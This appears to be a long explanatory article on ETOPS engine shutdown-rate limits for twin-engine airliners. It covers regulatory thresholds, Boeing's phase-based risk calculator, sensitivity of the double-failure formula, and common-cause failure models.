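The FAA divides in-flight shutdowns by engine hours, while EASA divides them by engine flight hours. Boeing asked the FAA to use engine flight hours too, but the FAA declined because the industry already had methods for tracking engine hours when ETOPS began in 1985. Engine hours include time running on the ground, which adds no in-flight shutdowns, so the FAA's method should give a slightly lower rate for the same engines.

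### What happens when a fleet exceeds its limit

Exceeding a limit starts an inquiry, and any penalty depends on what the inquiry finds. If the world fleet of a type exceeds its limit, the FAA asks the aircraft and engine manufacturers what they are doing about it. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order that may require corrections or withdraw the ETOPS approval.

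The FAA had proposed a paragraph committing it to check for an unsafe condition in any fleet whose shutdown rate exceeded the limit. The engine maker General Electric objected that existing FAA guidance did not treat a rate below two shutdowns per 10,000 engine cycles as unsafe. If a cycle is one flight, that threshold equals 0.025 shutdowns per 1,000 hours on eight-hour flights and 0.1 on two-hour flights. For engines that mostly fly short routes, it is therefore far looser than the ETOPS limits. The FAA replied that the guidance was only advisory, but dropped the paragraph because it already had the power to act.

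For an individual airline, the FAA looks at whether the shutdowns have something in common. It considers further action only if more shutdowns suggest that the airline's corrections are not working. It accepts that a small fleet may need up to a year to get back under the limit even if the corrections are working. If the FAA finds a common cause or a systemic problem, it may shorten the airline's permitted diversion time or revoke its approval until the airline has fixed the problem.

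The limits are also flexible at the approval stage, because each limit in Appendix K applies "unless otherwise approved by the FAA". A type slightly above the limit can still pass if, for example, its fleet is small.

### China's proposal for a tenfold cut

In its 2019 paper, China argued that these rates were out of date and proposed dividing all three airline levels by ten, to 0.005 per 1,000 hours for up to 120 minutes, 0.003 for up to 180, and 0.002 beyond that.

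The paper reports that shutdown rates fell for two widely used engine families, from 0.025 per 1,000 hours in 1989 to 0.005 for the CF6, and from 0.008 in 1999 to 0.002 for the CFM56. China was also worried about the newest engines, because some had suffered many shutdowns soon after entering service and still met the ETOPS requirement. China suggested that regulators wait for enough service data before granting ETOPS approval, rather than granting it at the same time as the type certificate, the basic approval of a new design.

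China's paper used a fleet of 100 twins flying ten hours a day, the same fleet size as in the FAA's example, to illustrate how loose the existing levels were. Such a fleet could have 36 shutdowns a year at the 120-minute level, 21 at the 180-minute level and 14 beyond that. The proposal would reduce those numbers to three, two and one. The paper added that a fleet of several thousand aircraft could have an "unbelievably high" number of shutdowns and still comply.

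China treats these levels as the maximum shutdown rates an airline may have, but in the United States they trigger a review, and the world fleet has to meet lower limits. The point about large fleets is stronger, because a limit per hour allows more accidents as traffic grows. At 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, a fleet of 3,000 twins flying ten hours a day, always two hours from an airport, would have one of its aircraft lose both engines to independent causes about once in nine years. For a fleet of 100, this would happen about once in 270 years.

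The proposal would add little protection against double failures beyond what the stricter existing limits provide. Dividing the shutdown rate r by ten divides the probability of a double failure by a hundred. At 0.002 shutdowns per 1,000 hours and a four-hour diversion, that probability would be about 0.03 in a billion, already well below EASA's target of one in a billion. The better argument for the cut is that regulators would react sooner to a troubled new engine.

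A limit of 0.002 shutdowns per 1,000 hours would burden smaller airlines. An airline would need at least 69 twins flying ten hours a day to have one shutdown a year and stay within the limit, compared with seven at the existing level of 0.02. Most reviews at small airlines would then follow a single shutdown, which the airline has to investigate anyway, so the rate would add almost no information.

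According to ICAO's *Report of the Technical Commission on Agenda Item 30* (2019), the Assembly's Technical Commission cautiously supported the idea. It backed a review by a group of experts, with industry taking part, to decide what action, if any, was needed. It wanted the conclusions to be based on data and to take account of current practice, to avoid unintended consequences. The Commission referred the matter to ICAO's Council to weigh against other priorities in the 2020–2022 budget, and did not endorse any of China's numbers.

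## How the answer changes with each input

The shutdown rate r affects the calculated risk of losing both engines more than any other input, because the formula squares it. Diversion time has a weaker effect, which shrinks as diversions get longer. Both results come from the simplified European formula, which uses one shutdown rate for the whole flight. A calculator patented by Boeing uses a separate rate for each phase of flight. It gives a lower total risk, much of which comes from shutdowns in the climb, where the diversion limit makes no difference.

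### Changing one input at a time

The example aircraft has 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours and makes an eight-hour flight with diversions of up to three hours. EASA's formula, 2r²t(T − t)/T, gives 1.5 double failures per billion flight hours. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others fixed.

| Input changed | New value | Double failures per billion flight hours | Compared with 1.5 |
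|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown rate r (0.02 per 1,000) | 0.01 | 0.38 | a quarter |
| | 0.03 | 3.4 | 2.25 times |
| | 0.04 | 6.0 | 4 times |
| Diversion time t (3 hours) | 1 hour | 0.70 | 53% lower |
| | 2 hours | 1.2 | 20% lower |
| | 4 hours | 1.6 | 7% higher |
| Flight duration T (8 hours) | 6 hours | 1.2 | 20% lower |
| | 12 hours | 1.8 | 20% higher |
| | 16 hours | 1.95 | 30% higher |
| Shutdown rate at maximum continuous thrust (twice r) | equal to r | 0.75 | half |
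| | four times r | 3.0 | double |

Doubling r quadruples the risk because it doubles both the chance of a first shutdown and the chance of a second. A rate 10% higher than expected raises the risk by 21%. To offset that by shortening diversions, a regulator would have to cut t from three hours to about 2.5.

Doubling the diversion time from one hour to two adds 71%, but doubling it again to four adds only a third.

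A longer flight raises the risk per flight hour a little, because the aircraft spends a larger share of its time at the full three hours from an airport. The risk per hour cannot exceed 2.4 in a billion, the figure for an aircraft that is always three hours away. The risk per flight grows faster, from 12 in a billion for an eight-hour flight to 31 in a billion for a 16-hour flight, because the flight has more hours and each is slightly riskier on average.

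The answer is proportional to the rate at maximum continuous thrust, which appears only once in the formula, for the remaining engine. If the estimate of that rate is wrong by a factor of two, the answer is also wrong by a factor of two.

### Why longer diversions stop adding risk

In the formula, t is the maximum time the aircraft can be from a landing. The eight-hour flight is at its three-hour maximum only for the middle two hours. Raising t would not change the diversion time after a shutdown in the other six hours, because the crew would land at the same airport as before.

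That middle stretch lasts T − 2t hours, so the risk rises with t at a rate of 2r²(T − 2t)/T. The risk is almost proportional to t when t is short, because nearly the whole flight is at the ceiling. It stops rising when t reaches half of T and the middle stretch disappears.

The risk of losing both engines rises with diversion time, but each added hour raises it less. For a 20-hour flight at 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, the risk is 0.19 per billion flight hours with a one-hour diversion and 0.36 with two hours. It reaches 0.75 at five hours, 0.99 at nine and 1.0 at ten.

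EASA's sample case has a ten-hour diversion, which puts it at the top of that curve. It is therefore a good worst case but a poor guide to how much diversion time matters. Changing ten hours to nine lowers the risk by just 1%, which might mislead someone into ignoring diversion time on any flight.

The flat top also hides the effect of slow diversions. If the aircraft flew more slowly than planned on one engine, so that every diversion took 20% longer, the average time to a landing would rise by 20% and so would the risk. Raising t by 20% gives a different result, because the formula treats a longer t as permission to fly farther from airports. On the eight-hour flight, changing t from 3 to 3.6 hours raises the risk by under 6%, and in the 20-hour sample, changing it from 10 to 12 hours lowers the risk. Anyone studying delays should instead leave t unchanged and multiply the final risk by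 the increase in diversion time, which is 1.2 in this example.

### What a twofold error in the shutdown rate does

Solving the formula for the permitted diversion time makes errors in r look much worse. The European target for diversions of up to 180 minutes is three in a billion per flight hour. Using the simpler expression 2r²t, that target would allow 3.75 hours at a shutdown rate of 0.02 per 1,000 engine hours. If the true rate were 0.04, it would allow only 56 minutes, less than the 60 minutes any twin may fly from an airport without ETOPS approval. If the true rate were 0.01, it would allow 15 hours.

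The effect is larger still for the longest diversions. With a target of one in a billion and a 20-hour flight, a rate of 0.01 allows the full ten hours. Doubling the rate to 0.02 cuts the permitted time to 80 minutes. Even a 10% error in the rate, from 0.010 to 0.011, cuts the permitted time from ten hours to 5.8. Near the top of the curve, t has so little effect on the risk that a regulator must cut hours of diversion time to offset a slight rise in r.

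Errors of this size are likely when the count is small. Five shutdowns in 250,000 engine hours give a measured rate of 0.02 per 1,000, but with 95% confidence the true rate could be anywhere from 0.0065 to 0.047. With the allowed risk set at three in a billion, the permitted diversion time could then be anywhere from about 40 minutes to 35 hours, which is longer than any airline flight. The count alone is therefore not enough to decide whether such a type should have a 60-minute or a 180-minute limit.

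Regulators reduce this problem by studying the causes of shutdowns as well as counting them. For each shutdown, EASA asks the manufacturer for the symptoms, the reason, the phase of flight and any comment on whether the crew could have restarted the engine. Boeing's calculator uses the phase of flight and the chance of a restart, but EASA's formula doesn't.

### A separate rate for each phase of flight

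The calculator appears in a patent application that Boeing filed in 2011. In *ETOPS IFSD Risk Calculator*, Heinzerling (2012) explains that regulators were using about a dozen equations for the risk of two independent shutdowns. Most regulations omit these equations because they are only rough approximations. The equations generally average the risk over a whole flight and combine cautious assumptions, which he thinks makes the result too high.

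Boeing had a commercial interest in a lower risk estimate. AOPA's *Turbine Pilot*, a 1999 article from an American pilots' association, describes Boeing as the company most responsible for promoting ETOPS. Heinzerling argues that regulators are "unnecessarily restricting aircraft operations" and that the calculator would encourage them to allow longer diversions, which would save fuel and let manufacturers win approval for more routes. Boeing obtained the European patent in December 2019, according to the European Patent Office's *ETOPS IFSD Risk Calculator* (2019). Patent examiners judge whether an invention is new, not whether its risk estimates are right, so the patent doesn't show that the calculator's data and assumptions are sound.

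The data cover one aircraft type from July 2005 to June 2008, during which it made 1.53 million flights averaging about five hours each. Its engines flew 15.4 million hours and shut down 62 times. To turn the counts into rates, Heinzerling assumes a 20-minute climb and a 25-minute descent on every flight.

| Phase | Shutdowns | Engine hours (millions) | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | Multiple of the overall rate |
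|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 31 | 1.0 | 0.030 | 7.4 |
| Cruise | 23 | 13.1 | 0.0018 | 0.44 |
| Descent | 8 | 1.3 | 0.0063 | 1.6 |
| Whole flight | 62 | 15.4 | 0.0040 | 1 |

Half of the shutdowns happened in the climb, which took less than 7% of the time. The climb's true share of the problems may be slightly higher, because several began in the climb but are listed in the table under the later phase when the crew shut the engine down.

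Other evidence shows that the shutdown rate varies over a flight. The FAA's *CAAM3 report*, a survey of engine-related safety events, lists 334 turbofan shutdowns for 2012, of which 31 (9%) happened below 1,500 feet. That is far more than an even spread would give, because an airliner spends only a few minutes of each flight that low. The survey does not separate climb from cruise at higher altitudes, so it cannot confirm the multiplier of 7.4. The cruise multiplier of 0.44 has some support because it is close to EASA's multiplier of 0.5, which is based on records from an earlier decade.

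### The same engines can have different overall rates

If the shutdown rate depends on the phase of flight, an airline's overall rate depends on how long its flights are. Suppose two airlines fly the aircraft in Boeing's data, and each phase has the same shutdown rate at both airlines. One makes two-hour flights and the other ten-hour flights. The first will record about 0.0075 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, and the second about 0.0029. The first airline's rate is higher because it takes off five times as often for the same number of hours.

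Squaring those two rates gives risks that differ by a factor of almost seven. This difference matters because the world fleet's rate covers all flights, not just ETOPS flights, as the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) confirms. An aircraft type that mostly flies short routes will therefore look less suitable for ocean crossings than it is, and one that flies only long routes will look better than it would if it flew short ones with the same engines.

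Using the overall rate can also make the wrong repairs look more effective. If Boeing had prevented half of the 31 climb shutdowns, the overall rate would have fallen by a quarter, and the risk calculated with the simple formula would have fallen by 44%. Preventing half of the 23 cruise shutdowns would have cut that calculated risk by only 34%. The phase-by-phase calculator ranks the two repairs in the opposite order. On the default flight worked through below, halving the climb rate cuts the risk of losing both engines by about 15%, while halving the cruise rate cuts it by about 50%. The cruise rate has more effect because it influences the chance of both the first and the second shutdown, while the climb rate influences only the first.

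### Restarts and the remaining engine

Crews sometimes shut down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning or a false sign of a clogged oil filter. Heinzerling calls a shutdown "hard" if the crew cannot safely restart the engine and run it at up to maximum continuous thrust for a long period. In Boeing's data, 27 of the 31 shutdowns in climb (87%), 18 of the 23 in cruise (78%) and all eight in descent were hard.

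The calculator uses these shares twice. First, it multiplies the risk by the chance that the crew cannot restart the first engine. Second, it lowers the shutdown rate of the remaining engine, on the assumption that no crew would stop its last engine over a doubtful warning. For a first shutdown in cruise, the two adjustments multiply the risk from the single-engine cruise by 0.78 × 0.78, or 0.61. Both adjustments are reasonable and correct two of the cruder assumptions in EASA's formula. But the cruise share rests on just five shutdowns that were not hard, so the true share of hard shutdowns could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 93%.

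The calculator then doubles the remaining engine's cruise rate to allow for the strain of flying alone. This is much milder than EASA's doubling because the cruise rate is less than half the overall rate, which EASA doubles. At an overall rate of 0.004 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, the remaining engine's rate is 0.008 under EASA's method and about 0.0035 under Boeing's, or 0.0027 after the allowance for unnecessary shutdowns.

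Heinzerling considers even this doubling very cautious. He reports that engine manufacturers put the true multiplier close to one, and adds that no second independent shutdown of this kind has ever happened. That record is almost no evidence for the manufacturers' view, though the view may be right. If each of the 334 shutdowns in the FAA's 2012 figures had left an aircraft to fly for an hour on one engine, one of those remaining engines would stop about once in 1,700 years at the cruise rate in Boeing's data. At twice that rate, the interval would be about 850 years, so a few decades without a case fit either rate equally well.

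Engine tests cannot settle the question either. To approve a type without service experience, EASA asks for a test of 3,000 simulated flights with deliberately unbalanced rotors, including three full-length diversions at maximum continuous thrust. For a 180-minute approval, the diversions total nine hours. At a rate of 0.04 per 1,000 hours, the chance of a failure in that time is about one in 2,800. The test therefore cannot measure a rate this low, though it can find a part that wears out quickly under strain.

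### Working the default flight

The calculator comes with a default flight of 9.1 hours, an overall rate of 0.004 per 1,000 engine hours and a 180-minute diversion limit. It divides the flight into five phases: climb, early cruise within an hour of an airport, a remote phase more than an hour from one, late cruise, and descent. For each phase it multiplies three probabilities:

- one engine stops during that phase
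- the other engine stops before the aircraft lands
- the crew cannot restart the first engine

Adding the five results gives the risk for the whole flight. Boeing's *ETOPS IFSD risk calculator*, the American version of the patent, lists the formula for each phase.

The remote phase lasts 4.35 hours. The aircraft enters and leaves it one hour from an airport and is farthest away in the middle, so a diversion takes 2.09 hours on average. About 15 minutes of that is the final descent, which has its own shutdown rate. The steps are:

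- chance of a first shutdown: 2 × 0.00000176 × 4.35 = 0.0000153, or one in 65,000
- chance that the other engine stops: 1.84 × 0.00000275 + 0.25 × 0.0000064 = 0.00000665, or one in 150,000
- chance that the first engine will not restart: 0.78
- all three: 0.0000153 × 0.00000665 × 0.78, or 7.9 in 100 billion

The climb lasts only 20 minutes, but the shutdown rate is so high that a first shutdown is more likely during the climb than in the whole remote phase. An aircraft that has just taken off is often so heavy that it would need an inspection after landing, so crews usually dump fuel first. Heinzerling allows 42 minutes until landing.

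- chance of a first shutdown: 2 × 0.0000296 × 0.333 = 0.0000197, or one in 51,000
- chance that the other engine stops: 0.45 × 0.00000275 + 0.25 × 0.0000064 = 0.00000284, or one in 350,000
- chance that the first engine will not restart: 0.87
- all three: 0.0000197 × 0.00000284 × 0.87, or 4.9 in 100 billion

| Phase | Length (hours) | First shutdowns per million flights | Average hours to landing | Double failures per 100 billion flights |
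|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 0.33 | 19.7 | 0.70 | 4.9 |
| Early cruise | 2 | 7.0 | 0.78 | 1.7 |
| Remote phase | 4.35 | 15.3 | 2.09 | 7.9 |
| Late cruise | 2 | 7.0 | 0.71 | 1.6 |
| Descent | 0.42 | 5.3 | 0.21 | 0.7 |
| Whole flight | 9.1 | 54.4 | | 16.8 |

The total is 1.7 in ten billion per flight. Heinzerling likewise puts the calculator's results for this flight on the order of one in ten billion. He compares these per-flight results with the acceptable level of one in a billion, which applies per flight hour. Dividing the total by the flight's 9.1 hours gives 1.8 in 100 billion per flight hour, so the margin is about nine times wider than in his comparison.

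### Comparison with the simple formula

For the same flight, with the same overall shutdown rate and a three-hour diversion, EASA's formula gives a risk of 6.4 in 100 billion per flight hour, 3.5 times the calculator's answer. Changing the calculator's assumptions one at a time shows where the difference comes from.

| Version | Double failures per 100 billion flight hours |
|---|---|
| Calculator with its default settings | 1.8 |
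| Without the adjustments for restarts and unnecessary shutdowns | 2.6 |
| With the remaining engine at twice the overall rate, as in EASA's formula | 3.2 |
| With both changes | 4.8 |
| EASA's formula | 6.4 |

The last step, from 4.8 to 6.4, mainly reflects the time spent on one engine. The average time to a landing over the flight is 2.0 hours in EASA's formula but 1.4 hours in the calculator, which accounts for the aircraft being close to airports early and late in cruise. The high shutdown rate in the climb partly offsets this difference.

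Much of the reduction therefore depends on how much extra strain we assume for the remaining engine, which is the input with the weakest evidence. If the manufacturers were right that running alone added no strain, the calculator's answer would fall by a further 29%, to 1.3 in 100 billion.

At the low shutdown rate of Boeing's aircraft, the choice between the two methods makes little difference, because even EASA's formula gives a risk about one-sixteenth of the one-in-a-billion target. The choice matters for less reliable engines. Under EASA's formula, this flight would meet the target at an overall shutdown rate of up to about 0.016 per 1,000 engine hours. Under the calculator, the limit would be about 0.029, well above the FAA's limit of 0.02 for 180-minute approvals. A regulator who adopted the calculator without tightening anything else would accept engines that shut down almost twice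 as often.

### The part a diversion limit cannot change

On the default flight, the climb contributes 4.9 in 100 billion, or 29% of the risk. The climb's contribution is the same whether the diversion limit is 60 minutes or 300, because a crew that loses an engine in the climb returns to the departure airport or lands nearby.

Raising the limit above 180 minutes does not change the default flight, because its remote phase is short enough that the airports at either end are never much more than three hours away. To show the effect better, the next table extends the remote phase to make the whole flight 14 hours long and keeps every other setting the same.

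| Diversion limit | Climb | Remote phase | Whole flight | Whole flight by EASA's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 4.9 | 13.5 | 22.3 | 77 |
| 3 hours | 4.9 | 17.7 | 26.5 | 106 |
| 4 hours | 4.9 | 21.8 | 30.7 | 128 |
| 5 hours | 4.9 | 25.4 | 34.2 | 144 |

All figures are double failures per 100 billion flights. Doubling the diversion time limit from two hours to four raises the calculator's total by 38%, compared with 67% in the simple formula. The climb and the final descent to the diversion airport each add a fixed amount of risk, however far away the airport is.

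A longer limit can also shorten the flight. In Heinzerling's example of Buenos Aires to Auckland, a 180-minute limit forces a long detour, a 240-minute limit allows a shorter path and a 300-minute limit allows nearly the best one. In the 14-hour case, raising the limit from three hours to five increases the risk per flight of two independent failures by 29%, or by 13% if the more direct route also saves an hour over the ocean. The smaller increase supports part of Boeing's case for longer limits.

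The climb also changes the comparison between ocean crossings and ordinary flights. If the same aircraft makes a two-hour flight and is never more than an hour from an airport, the calculator gives 6.6 double failures per 100 billion flights, far fewer than for the default ocean crossing. But the short flight has a higher rate per 100 billion flight hours, 3.3 compared with 1.8 for the ocean crossing, because the risk of the climb is spread over fewer hours. The 3.3 is somewhat too high, since a lightly fuelled aircraft would not need 42 minutes to land, but with 24 minutes the hourly rate would still be 2.6.

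This does not mean that the ocean crossing is safer, because the calculation counts every loss of both engines equally. A crew that loses both close to an airport may still reach a runway, as Heinzerling notes about double failures during the descent, but in mid-ocean there is no runway within gliding distance. Even if a diversion limit removes only part of the total risk, it controls where a double failure can happen and how long the crew must depend on one engine, which is its main use.

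### How precise the calculator is

Splitting the data by phase removes one source of error, but each rate is then based on fewer shutdowns. The overall rate is based on 62 shutdowns. Allowing only for chance, the 95% range for the risk calculated from that rate runs from about 40% below the calculated figure to 65% above it. The cruise rate is based on only 23 shutdowns. Varying only that rate across its 95% range gives a total for the default flight of 10 to 29 double failures per 100 billion flights, compared with the calculated 16.8.

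The multipliers also come from a single aircraft type. A user can enter any overall rate, and the calculator scales the rates for climb, cruise and descent in proportion. An engine whose shutdowns follow a different pattern, for example because of a fault that appears only after hours in cruise, would need its own multipliers. Heinzerling expects the pattern to change as better maintenance prevents shutdowns during climb, which would bring the cruise rate closer to the overall rate.

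Several of the other settings are cautious. For the remote phase of a flight like the default one, the calculator leaves out any airports between the two ends, although some routes pass directly over one. It also treats a hard shutdown as final, although crews have sometimes restarted such engines in an emergency and got useful thrust. Two hours of early cruise is also short for many real routes, some of which have more than eight.

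The calculator multiplies single-engine rates, as the simple formula does, so it assumes the engines fail independently. None of its settings accounts for a single cause that stops both engines.

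## What happens when the engines do not fail independently

In the formula 2r²t, the remaining engine is as likely to stop as any other engine of its type. For the example aircraft, with 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours and a three-hour diversion, that chance is 0.00006, or about one in 17,000. This chance is so small that even a weak link between the two engines' failures can add more to the risk of losing both.

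Engine failures can be linked in three ways. One cause, such as contaminated fuel, can stop both engines. Both can fly through the same bad conditions, which make each more likely to stop. Or the loss of one engine can put extra strain on the other.

Yellman's 1998 aviation safety conference paper, *Redundancy Killers*, sorts double failures slightly differently, into unrelated failures, failures with a common external cause, and failures where one leads to the next. The calculation depends mainly on how likely the second engine is to stop. If debris from a bursting engine wrecks the other, the effect is like that of a shared cause, whereas hours at high thrust only raise the remaining engine's failure rate.

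### One cause that stops both engines

The shared fraction, β (beta), is the share of first shutdowns whose cause also stops the other engine before landing. First shutdowns still happen at a rate of 2r per flight hour. In a fraction β of them the second engine is certain to stop, and in the rest its chance of stopping is rt, as before. The probability of losing both is therefore

probability per flight hour = 2r × [β + (1 − β)rt] ≈ 2βr + 2r²t

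The two terms are equal when β = rt, which for the example aircraft is one in 17,000. In a billion flight hours, a fleet of these aircraft has 40,000 first shutdowns, and 2.4 of them are followed by an independent second one. If another 2.4 of the 40,000 came from a cause that stopped both engines, the risk would double.

Shutdown records cannot show that β is below this break-even level. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 50,000 first shutdowns, none with a shared cause. The FAA's engine survey lists 334 shutdowns for 2012, and at that rate it would take 150 years to collect that many. Even if none of the 62 shutdowns in Boeing's data had a shared cause, they would rule out only a β above about 5%.

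A shared cause also changes how much each input matters. If β is one in 1,000, the shared term is 40 double failures per billion flight hours and the total is 42.4. Halving the shutdown rate roughly halves that total, although it cuts the independent term to a quarter. Halving the diversion time lowers the total by only 3%, because the shared term does not depend on diversion time.

But some shared causes act slowly. If a mechanic makes the same mistake on both engines and they leak oil at different speeds, the second may run dry an hour after the first. A crew close to an airport could land in that hour. For causes like this, β rises with diversion time, so a shorter diversion limit does reduce the risk.

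### Why better engines make shared causes more important

The break-even share is rt, so it falls as engines become more reliable. For a three-hour diversion:

| Shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | Independent double failures per billion flight hours | Break-even β | Shared double failures per billion flight hours if β is one in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15 | one in 6,700 | 100 |
| 0.02 | 2.4 | one in 17,000 | 40 |
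| 0.01 | 0.6 | one in 33,000 | 20 |
| 0.004 | 0.1 | one in 83,000 | 8 |
| 0.002 | 0.02 | one in 170,000 | 4 |

Shared causes account for 87% of the total risk in this table at 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, and for more than 99% at 0.002.

The last column assumes that β stays the same as engines improve, which may be too optimistic. A stronger bearing prevents independent failures but doesn't keep the aircraft from running out of fuel. If engineers cut the shutdown rate from 0.02 to 0.002 only by removing independent causes, and shared causes still stop both engines 40 times per billion flight hours, β rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100. The total falls only from 42.4 to 40.0 per billion flight hours, even though 2r²t, the estimate for independent failures, falls by a factor of 100.

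More engines would not solve this problem either. Jones (2025), of NASA's Ames Research Center, explains in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* that redundancy cannot bring the chance of total failure below the chance of a common-cause failure. Jones finds that adding more than two or three identical units usually gives little extra reliability.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers in nuclear power and other industries have the same problem with backup pumps, valves and generators. Their simplest method is the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fixed share of each component's failures come from causes that disable all components of that kind at once. Jones puts the typical share at one tenth.

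That tenth is a share of one component's failures, whereas the β used here is a share of first shutdowns, which is about half as large. Suppose each of two engines stops 100 times, and ten of those stops come from causes that stop both engines. Those ten stops are 10% of each engine's failures. There are 190 separate events (90 on each engine alone and ten on both), so about 5% of first shutdowns have a shared cause.

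An example in TU Graz's *Superordinate Issues*, a chapter on engine safety from an Austrian university, contains the same factor of two. The chapter follows Yellman's categories and considers a two-hour flight. Its numbers fit a chance of two in 10,000 that a given engine fails during the flight:

- If the failures are unrelated, the chance of losing both is 0.0002 × 0.0002, or four in 100 million. (The chapter labels this as the chance that the first engine fails, but its later comparisons make sense only if it is the chance of losing both.)
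- If one failure in 100 also wrecks the other engine, the chance is 2 × 0.0002 ÷ 100, or four in a million, because either engine can start the chain.
- If one in 100 of each engine's failures comes from an outside event that stops both, the chance is 0.0002 ÷ 100, or two in a million, because a single event accounts for a failure on each side.

American nuclear regulators use a refinement called the alpha factor model, which counts failure events. For a group of two components, "alpha 2" is the share of those events that disable both, so it corresponds directly to β. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) lists the average values that analysts have used as a starting point for US nuclear plants. The average alpha 2 was 4.7% based on data from 1980 to 1995, and later estimates range from 1.7% to 4.1%.

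These percentages include cases in which the components were only partly degraded or failed at slightly different times. Complete failures of both components make up slightly less than half of the shared total in the 1.7% estimate, so counting only those would give about 0.8%.

The share also depends on the cause. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an overall value of 1.1% for motor-driven pumps that fail to start, but 1.5% for design causes, 1.9% for human causes and 3.5% for environmental causes, such as debris or extreme temperatures. The share probably varies even more for aircraft engines, so a single β is an average over very different kinds of shutdown.

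*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) likewise bases its beta factors for the petroleum industry on operating experience. Aviation regulators have published no comparable figure for the engines of twin-engine aircraft.

If β for aircraft engines were between 1% and 5%, as these nuclear figures suggest, the example aircraft would lose both engines 400 to 2,000 times per billion flight hours, about 170 to 830 times the independent risk. But nuclear pumps may sit idle for weeks, and the same fault can stay hidden in two of them until someone tries to start them. Aircraft engines run continuously, so faults are usually noticed sooner, and the aircraft loses both engines only if the second stops within hours of the first. The true β for engines is therefore probably lower, although we can't tell from this argument how much lower.

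Dependence between failures will not get easier to measure as reliability improves. The 2026 paper reports that common-cause events at US nuclear plants fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. Ma and colleagues warn that they may need a new method because so few failures are left to count.

### Conditions that both engines share

Engines can also tend to fail together without any single event that stops both. Poor fuel, hail, ice, or recent rushed maintenance on both engines makes each engine more likely to stop on that flight. Failures are then correlated across the fleet, even if they are independent given the conditions on each flight.

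Let R be the shutdown rate on a particular flight, and r its average over all flights. The risk on that flight is 2R²t, so the fleet's average risk depends on the average of R². This is always at least as large as r², and the difference is the variance of R, a standard measure of how widely a quantity varies:

average probability per flight hour = 2t × (r² + variance of R)

Suppose that 99% of flights have an ordinary shutdown rate and 1% have a rate 50 times as high. Taking the ordinary rate as 1:

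- average rate: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 50 = 1.49
- square of the average: 1.49² = 2.22
- average of the squares: 0.99 × 1² + 0.01 × 50² = 25.99
- ratio: 25.99 ÷ 2.22 = 11.7

The risk of losing both engines is almost 12 times what the average shutdown rate implies. At an average of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the risk is 28 double shutdowns per billion flight hours instead of 2.4. The bad flights account for a third of all single shutdowns and 96% of the double ones. Even on a bad flight, an engine has only a one in 500 chance of stopping during a three-hour diversion, so an investigator might see no connection between the two failures.

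Small differences matter much less. If half of all flights had a rate 50% above average and the other half a rate 50% below it, the risk would be only 25% higher than the formula gives. Rare but extreme conditions raise the risk far more. If 0.1% of flights had 500 times the ordinary rate, those flights would again account for a third of all single shutdowns, and the average rate would be almost the same as in the first case. But the risk of losing both engines would be 112 times what the average implies. A regulator who knew only the fleet's average could not tell these cases apart.

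Conditions that raise the shutdown rate make double failures more common than the average rate implies only if they affect both engines on the same flight and last into the diversion. If one engine in 100 is badly built, and airlines install engines without regard to this, the faults do not have this effect. They do if the bad engines tend to end up on the same aircraft, for example because one workshop overhauled both. Shutdown rates are also high during the climb, but the aircraft has usually stopped climbing long before a diversion ends.

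Software engineers found the same effect when they tried to make programs safer by having separate teams write versions of a program to the same specification. The computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum, that the versions can fail together even if the programmers never communicate.

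In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the "intensity" of an input is the proportion of programmers whose version of the program would fail on it. The probability that two randomly chosen versions both fail on an input is its intensity squared. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail exceeds the product of their separate failure rates by the variance of the intensity. The formula for engines is the same, with flights in place of inputs. Eckhardt and Lee proved that the versions fail independently only if every input has the same intensity, apart from inputs that never occur.

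For example, suppose half of all programmers get the same difficult 1% of inputs wrong, and everyone gets the other inputs right. Each version fails on 0.5% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on one input in 40,000, but here they both fail on one in 400. A majority vote among three versions fails on half of those difficult inputs, or 0.5% of all inputs, so it is no better than a single program.

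Eckhardt and Lee observed that hardware designers had not worried about components failing together, because they assumed that hardware fails mainly through wear, which happens separately in each component. That assumption is reasonable for a bearing, but not for fuel, weather or maintenance, which can affect both engines at once.

Improving the individual parts may also make their remaining failures more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off in software, where testing makes each version of a program more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse.

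### Extra load on the remaining engine

When one engine stops, the other usually has to work harder. If this multiplies its shutdown rate by k, its chance of stopping during the diversion rises from rt to krt, and the risk becomes

probability per flight hour ≈ 2r × krt = 2kr²t

EASA's formula already allows for this by setting k to 2. According to the TU Graz chapter, it is also doubtful that the remaining engine's failure rate stays unchanged, and the first failure may come during take-off, when the aircraft needs the most thrust.

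Extra load on the remaining engine undermines the calculation less than a shared cause does, because it multiplies a shutdown rate that is already very small. To raise the example aircraft's risk as much as a β of one in 1,000, the load would have to multiply that rate by about 18, or by 84 for an engine with 0.004 shutdowns per 1,000 hours. EASA's multiplier of two is far below both figures.

However, load and shared conditions can reinforce each other. If the remaining engine's shutdown rate doubles under load on every flight, and 1% of flights have 50 times the ordinary rate, the risk of losing both engines is about 23 times the risk calculated from the average rate. High thrust may also raise the shutdown rate more in an engine that has taken in poor fuel or volcanic ash than in a healthy one, which would make the combined effect even larger.

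Besides adding load to the second engine, the first failure can cause it to stop. Fragments from a bursting engine can hit the other one. TU Graz considers this a danger mainly where the engines are close together, as on many fighters. The crew can also respond to a failure by mistakenly shutting down the healthy engine. Both cases belong in β because the second engine stops regardless of its ordinary failure rate.

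### Pierre Sprey's estimate

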